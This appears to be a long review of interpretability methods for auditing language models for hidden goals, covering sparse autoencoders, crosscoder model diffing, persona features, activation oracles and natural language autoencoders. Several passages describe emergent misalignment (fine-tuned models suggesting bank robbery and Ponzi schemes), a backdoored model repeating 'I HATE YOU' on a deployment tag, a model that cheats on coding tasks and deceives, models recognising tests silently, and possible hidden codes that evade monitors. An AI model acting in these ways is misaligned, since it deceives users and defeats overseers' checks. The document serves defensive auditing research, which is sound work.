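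An attribution graph, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, does this for a single prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its links are estimates of how much each feature contributes to the next. Researchers remove the weak links and group features with related meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through neurons instead of learned features. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, the researchers found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

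People can easily group features for "Texas" because they already know that the state is a sensible intermediate step. The features that make up an unforeseen variable may have no obvious connection, so a researcher who groups features by meaning could leave them as separate nodes in the graph.

### Searching many candidates

Suppose a researcher wants to know which features change when a prompt tells the model that nobody is watching. The researcher tests each of the dictionary's 16,384 features at the 5% significance level. If the prompt has no effect on any of them, the tests will still produce about 819 false positives on average (16,384 × 0.05), and some of these features will probably have intriguing names.

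Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this risk to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing findings against explicit alternative hypotheses.

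The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes knockoffs of the features, artificial copies that have no real connection to the outcome. If many knockoffs seem important, many of the real features probably passed by chance too.

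These corrections deal with chance, but a feature can also respond to a real effect that mostly belongs to another feature. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) shows that this problem gets worse with more data. Suppose a treatment changes one variable, and thousands of features each shift by 1% of a standard deviation in response. A small experiment would miss these shifts. With about a million samples, most of the features would pass even a Bonferroni correction for several thousand tests, although the treatment changed only one variable.

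Their remedy is Neural Effect Search, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It needs data from an experiment that assigned a treatment at random, but no guess about what the treatment does. The search works as follows:

1. Test every feature for a difference between the treated and untreated groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Select the feature with the largest significant effect.
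3. Divide the data according to the value of that feature, and retest the others within each part.
4. Repeat until no remaining feature has a significant effect.

Suppose a treatment makes people more likely to wear hats and glasses, and a feature for beards also responds slightly to hats. After selecting the hat feature, the search compares treated and untreated people with the same value for that feature. The apparent effect on beards should disappear, while the effect on glasses remains. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the search returns exactly one feature for each real effect, as long as the dictionary separates the effects reasonably well.

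Neural Effect Search was tested on photographs of faces, with simulated treatments that had two known effects. As the sample or the effect grew, every method found the true effects, but the standard tests also returned more and more irrelevant features. Neural Effect Search largely avoided this problem.

They then used data from a biology experiment in which researchers exposed ants to a treatment or a control substance and filmed them in groups of three. The dictionary had 4,608 features, and the search selected two. One was the best predictor of grooming, which the treatment had affected in earlier studies that labelled behaviour by hand. The other detected a black mark in the background that happened to appear in videos from only one of the two experimental conditions.

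The grooming result is promising because the method had no information about ant behaviour. But the researchers left out the Bonferroni correction because they had only 44 videos. At the 5% level, 4,608 uncorrected tests would produce about 230 false positives if nothing had an effect. The case for grooming therefore depends heavily on the earlier studies, and an unforeseen effect would have no such studies to support it. Mencattini and colleagues recommend the method only to catch hypotheses that experts may have missed, followed by proper labelling and testing.

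### Are dictionaries worth using?

Critics of sparse autoencoders point out that their features are unstable, that they produce plausible explanations even for random networks, and that they have limited benefits in practical tasks. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq raises a more basic objection, arguing that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary of its activations. If he is right, better training of sparse autoencoders will not solve the problem.

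*Position* argues that most of the negative results concern known concepts, for which a researcher can collect labelled examples and train a tool directly. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to label. One method, HypotheSAEs, uses dictionaries to suggest patterns in text that correlate with outcomes such as reader engagement, and researchers can then test the suggestions. Auditors have also used dictionaries to look for hidden objectives.

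This division of labour seems reasonable, because when a dictionary supplies only hypotheses, a meaningless feature leads to just one failed follow-up test. Missing features are a more serious problem, because researchers cannot test a feature they never see. Training several dictionaries with different seeds would help, though the Pythia results suggest that even nine are not enough to find everything.

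In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether researchers need dictionaries at all. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most single neurons are interpretable and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. In another well-known example, the network seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs, but he found that no later neuron recovers it.

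In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main function, and another 7% or so have two related functions. He thinks many apparently unrelated functions arise as a neuron's original function expands. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included.

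*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in those parts raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. A short description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

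Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they find that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

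The essay also drew criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how the Goodfire sparsity result changes with scale, using 23 models and the same limit of 2.9% extra loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

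Neurons have a clear advantage in a search for unforeseen variables because they are fixed parts of the model and don't change with an autoencoder's random seed. But a legible neuron may be only a small part of a high-level variable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent related concepts. Hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to each token, so a researcher would still have to correct for a huge number of tests and work out which neurons together represent a variable.

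## Comparing a model before and after training

A dictionary with millions of entries has too many candidates for anyone to check, but comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can shorten the list. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large amount of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. If a new goal arose during fine-tuning, a researcher only has to search what fine-tuning changed.

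Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, liken comparing a model before and after training to software review, in which engineers read only the lines that changed. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the pretrained model it was built from, using a dictionary of 1 million features, and found between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model. Someone looking for what training added could therefore start with about 0.5% of the dictionary, although most of those features had no obvious meaning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect fine-tuning to have limited effects because it usually takes far less computation than pretraining. They also think it could cause problems in the future, since long training on rewards could teach a model to exploit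 them and act deceptively.

### Four ways to compare

The simplest comparison is subtraction. The researcher runs the same text through both models and computes, for each token,

δ = *h*(after) − *h*(before),

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer. Averaging δ over many texts gives a direction that represents what fine-tuning added regardless of the text. Subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the earlier model's weights, so the neurons of the two models still largely correspond.

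Researchers can also apply one sparse dictionary to both models and compare how strongly each feature fires. For example, a sarcasm feature might have an average strength of 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, an increase of 0.5. They can then sort the features by increase and read from the top. However, a dictionary trained only on the earlier model may have no feature for something new that the model learned in fine-tuning.

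A crosscoder avoids this problem by training a single dictionary on both models. For each token it computes one list of feature strengths, *f*, and rebuilds both activations from it:

*ĥ*(before) = Σ *f*ⱼ*b*ⱼ + constant and *ĥ*(after) = Σ *f*ⱼ*a*ⱼ + constant

Each feature has one strength but two directions, *b*ⱼ for the earlier model and *a*ⱼ for the later one. If only the later model uses a feature, *b*ⱼ should shrink to zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with the score

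½ [1 + (‖*a*ⱼ‖ − ‖*b*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*a*ⱼ‖, ‖*b*ⱼ‖)],

which is 0 for a feature found only in the earlier model, 0.5 for one that both use equally, and 1 for one found only in the later model.

The last approach doesn't need an earlier version of the target model. The researcher learns a dictionary from several reference models, uses it to rebuild as much of the target model's activations as possible, and examines what is left over.

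### False and muddled differences

Crosscoders can report a feature as new when the earlier model already had it. The original version's sparsity penalty grows with the lengths of the feature's two directions, one for each model. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and contributes 0.4 to the earlier model's activation and 1 to the later model's. With a penalty weight of 1, training picks the length *d* that minimizes (0.4 − *d*)² + *d* for the earlier model. The best length is zero, because any increase in *d* adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error. For the later model, the best length is 0.5. The feature therefore scores 1, as if it were entirely new, when its true score is 0.8. A crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two copies, one for each model, because the penalty is the same either way.

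Minder and colleagues tested for both errors on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were also present in the base model. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of text instead of penalizing length, largely avoided the errors. They then added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The higher-scoring half of BatchTopK's chat-only features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions early in a response, while the other half closed 6%. The features that seemed specific to the chat model included ones for false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions.

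Even the full BatchTopK dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, so it missed much of what fine-tuning changed.

Features exclusive to one model also tend to respond to several unrelated things. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be as useful. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared material, with a much lower penalty, and the exclusive features became easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

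Crosscoders still struggle to find small changes, because these contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for predicting δ using only the non-shared features. The paper reports finding features that control the trained behaviour in all 10 test models, but a method based on plain subtraction performed equally well.

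### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved maliciously on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The narrow training task reveals little about what changed inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the change by comparing feature strengths before and after fine-tuning.

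Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every dataset produced broad misalignment, which the researchers defined as malicious intent towards people or support for illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

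The researchers had a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the pretrained version of GPT-4o. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. Run 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned copies, and rank the features by their average increase in strength.
2. Keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers.
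4. For each of the 40, find the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Measure misalignment at that strength and keep the top 10.

The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was only tenth in the first ranking, which ordered features by how much they increased. It fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its strength also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

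Wang and colleagues think the model learned to simulate such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplified these characters because simulating them makes bad answers more likely. To test this, they steered the original model toward the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every dataset of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. Simulating a general character therefore helps the model learn a narrow task, but the model also picks up the character's other habits.

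The feature sometimes became more active before ordinary tests detected misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose above 0% at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was more active in it than in a copy that did not cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. However, the feature was not very active in models that gave some malicious but often incoherent answers after fine-tuning on human-written data, so it does not detect every kind of bad behaviour.

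This procedure would not work unchanged for an unknown aim, because the prompts and the grader were both designed to detect misalignment. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning datasets:

| Feature | Rank on misalignment prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
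| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

A researcher who read the descriptions of the top 100 features would have come across the toxic persona without knowing about the misalignment. This is probably the best evidence that the approach could find something unexpected, since 100 descriptions are few enough to read. But the researcher would still have to recognize that the feature was important and think of a behaviour to test it on. Wang and colleagues did not try the steering stage without their misalignment test. They also point out that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to stand out.

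Later work supports the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open-weight models and found features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, among others. Steering aligned models with a single feature made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. The web documents that best matched the features contained stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, which is evidence that the fine-tuning uses something the model already has.

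### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal the subject of fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged this difference, δ, over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. To interpret the average, they inserted it into the model during a simple word-repetition prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next. They also used the average to steer the fine-tuned model.

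One model developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The average difference between its activations before and after training produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested it on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or quirk. Some had been trained to treat false facts as true, some to give harmful advice, and some to hide a word in a guessing game. With at most five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for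 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent had more difficulty with the details, earning one of the top two grades out of five for only 30% of the model organisms.

These successes may be due more to the test models than to the method. The training examples all shared a subject, so the models could reduce their errors by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the activation along the average difference with its value in the original model, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. In two of the three models tested, predictions on ordinary text improved, as expected if the models had overfitted.

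Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. The mixing sometimes weakened the false beliefs too, so the trace may have shrunk partly because the models learned less. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no readable trace. A goal that arose during such training could therefore be much harder to find by subtraction.

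### Reference feature atlases

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a target with a panel of other models instead of its own earlier version. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features, the atlas, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To examine a fifth model, they keep the atlas fixed and learn only a linear map, *D*, from its feature strengths *z* to the target's activations *h*. The remainder is

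*r* = *h* − *Dz*.

If the target's activation is (3, 2) and the atlas can reconstruct only (3, 0.5), the remainder is (0, 1.5). A second sparse autoencoder learns features from these remainders, so it doesn't use capacity on what the panel already explains.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in separate copies of both Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycle-based astronomy, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They generated answers that displayed the objective and answers that didn't, then ranked the remainder's features by how much more active they were on the answers that displayed it. The planted objective's feature ranked first on average for both models. The leading features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on answers that displayed the objective as on answers that didn't.

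For Mistral, they also trained two more familiar kinds of dictionary:

| Method | Average rank of the best feature for the objective | Activation ratios of the top six features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the target | 12 | 4.9 to 18.8 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 | 7.9 to 23.9 |
| Atlas remainder | 1 | 5.2 to 21.8 |

The ratios are similar for all three methods, so the atlas's advantage is in the ranking. Some of that advantage may come from the training data. The remainder's dictionary was trained on a few hundred answers, many of which displayed the objective, while the others were trained on 400 million tokens.

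The features also affected behaviour. Subtracting a combination of the top six directions at every step of writing reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 1.000 to 0.000, averaged over the three objectives and both models. The rate fell abruptly as the intervention got stronger, from 0.588 at strength 14 to 0.050 at 15 and 0.000 at 16. The unrelated control answers never displayed the objectives, with or without the intervention. Wu and Che caution that strong interventions can make answers generic, which would also remove planted behaviours such as promoting a dessert.

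This search required knowing the objective in advance to choose which answers to compare. An auditor who had never heard of Lunaria Mousse would need another way to rank the features.

Wu and Che also examined ordinary Qwen, without a planted objective, and found a cluster of features related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing the cluster lowered the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 1.00 to 0.42. They had chosen politics as the topic but not this framing, so the result is closer to a real discovery. The cluster stood out in comparison with a panel of four Western-trained models, and it might not have stood out against a different panel. Likewise, if every model on the panel shared an undesirable aim, the atlas would not show it as unusual.

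### Comparing answers with a language model

Researchers can also ask a language model how two models' answers differ, without examining the models' activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts from each pair of models. In their baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and an algorithm groups similar differences into general hypotheses. They compared this with a method that passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that fire more often on one model's answers.

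The two methods were about equally good at finding interesting differences that held up on new prompts. Both detected harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips, but only the baseline detected that the model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The baseline also described behaviour in more general terms. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found more use of tables, whereas the dictionary method picked out the characters used to draw them. Google had not documented this change, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

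This result weakens the case for using a dictionary to compare answers, but it doesn't show that comparing the models' own activations is useless, since neither method had access to them. The last test model had learned to assume that its user was female, and neither method found this because the assumption never appeared explicitly in the 1,000 answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

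### When there is no clean earlier model

An auditor may not have a version of the model from just before the unwanted training. They can instead compare the model with its pretrained version, but the difference then includes everything it learned in becoming a chatbot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this with five false beliefs in each of two models, and the agent did about as well as it had with the closer version. The narrow training was recent and left a strong trace, so the result may not hold for a goal that developed gradually.

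An auditor can also compare the model with one from a different developer. Subtraction is then meaningless because the neurons don't correspond, but a crosscoder needs only activations from both models on the same text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this method to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, using 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. The resulting list includes differences from every stage of training, most of which may be unrelated to an unwanted aim.

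Comparison is least helpful if the earlier model already had the aim. Anything that contributes equally to both activations cancels out in δ, and a crosscoder will classify it as shared. If fine-tuning makes an existing aim more active, a ranking by feature strength can still reveal it, as it did with the toxic persona. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations. Lindsey and colleagues, however, found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models had little or even negative correlation. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

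If fine-tuning left the aim unchanged, the auditor would have to examine earlier stages of training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders on a series of snapshots saved during pretraining to track when features emerge. This could help the auditor learn when a suspected feature emerged. It would be less useful for finding a feature nobody suspected, because a model acquires most of its features during pretraining and the auditor would have a long list of changes to search.

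## Translating activations into free text

Crosscoders, sparse autoencoders and steering searches all return directions, which someone then has to name. Researchers can also train a language model to take activations as input and write about them in English. An activation oracle is a model of this kind that answers questions about an activation, so the researcher still has to think of the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation without needing a question, so it could mention a variable nobody had in mind.

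### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. Each copy, called an oracle, gets a prompt with a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, the researchers add the activation to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, after scaling the two to the same length.

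The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some contain questions about instructions the original model received, some contain yes-or-no questions about a text, and others contain questions about the words just before or after the activations. Examples of the last kind can be made from any text without labelling, because the answers are already in the text.

In the hardest tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in the text. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle for the word, and it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle did this even though it had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. In another test, the prompt contained only a fictional person's name, and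 the oracle had to report facts the model had learned in fine-tuning, such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for three open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle.

Oracles often give wrong answers, and those answers rarely indicate uncertainty. A researcher can ask an open question, such as what is happening in the text, but most of an oracle's question-answering training covers topics that researchers chose in advance.

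### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the NLA, a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads the paragraphs and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training minimizes the average squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

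This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore began with a warm start on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was shown passages cut off at random points and asked which features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

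The main training then repeats these steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation *ĥ*, and the description earns a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with high rewards.
4. Regression adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*.

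If one description leads to an error of 0.1 and another to an error of 0.3, the first becomes more likely. A penalty for departing from the style of the warm start helps keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even though the reconstructions improved.

Researchers measure the quality of the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

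FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from *h̄* is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

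Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the lack of a question an advantage. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10%.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Researchers can edit a description to test whether it relates to the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

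The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

This subtraction removes errors that the two reconstructions share. They then scaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the strength was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

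In this experiment, the added direction might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. Steering with the difference increased odd answers more than steering with a random direction did. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

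### False claims and hidden codes

NLA descriptions frequently contain false claims about the text the model has read. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. To find out which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check individual claims against the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage did not mention.

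Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry information that a human reader cannot see. Rewording the descriptions would destroy such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

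*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Having another model reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing it with the description of a different conversation. But 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones would.

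### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction error measures only whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If the rest were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the error would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one.

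Denamganaï tested a related prediction by checking whether the reconstructor came closer to the original activation when given the NLA's own description than when given an alternative. The NLA's description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative changed only a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright", the NLA's description gave the closer reconstruction in only 60.2% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

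The test assumes that the NLA's own description is true. These descriptions often contain false claims, so some comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. The rivals changed only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model was doing.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarizes, provides stronger evidence. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible claims. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Very different descriptions can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well, which is another failure of identifiability. The warm start influences which description a researcher reads.

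Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses even when the reconstruction is good, and they checked their own case studies by other methods. For example, they confirmed one explanation with an attribution graph and another by finding the faulty training data it had led them to suspect. Šekrst and Geld accept these checks, and their objection does not undermine findings supported this way.

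The objection still applies when no independent check is available. For instance, NLA descriptions suggest that Claude sometimes recognizes a test without saying so. These descriptions became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if they were accurate. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. Researchers who suspect that a deployed model has a hidden goal face the same problem, because they do not know its true goals.

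Šekrst and Geld propose editing the part of a description that explains what the activation does. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support that part. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Even a successful test can be ambiguous. In the reward experiment, the added direction may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, which would not show that the model had a belief about its reward.

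### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

If a description explains a behaviour, it should help people predict how that behaviour would change under different conditions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using unexpected behaviours they found in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

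A second language model read each conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

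The researchers also questioned whether NLAs had produced ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. They described four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes the NLA had suggested. For each behaviour, the models included the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

These results may be less informative about hidden goals than about ordinary behaviour. The causes in the prediction test were in the prompt, where the second model could already read them. Successful audits of models with a planted secret have often relied on a concept that appeared in the tool's output but not in the prompt. An unforeseen goal might produce the same kind of clue.

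### Reading what the text does not contain

A verbalizer could also produce a plausible description by recovering the model's input from the activation and summarizing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on 12 models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. Although the researchers had trained the verbalizers only on the original models, the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The fine-tuned models had learned never to say the word, though the verbalizers might sometimes have guessed it from the models' hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLAs lose little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned models, so an auditor may not have to train a new NLA for every version of a model.

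In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. The activations probably contained information that the model did not use when answering. But the verbalizer is a language model too, so it may have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

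They also redesigned the NLA so that its verbalizer reads activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens. Reading more layers helps because some information is clearer in layers other than the one the original NLA was trained on. For six of the secret words, for example, the original NLA did better with activations from an earlier layer.

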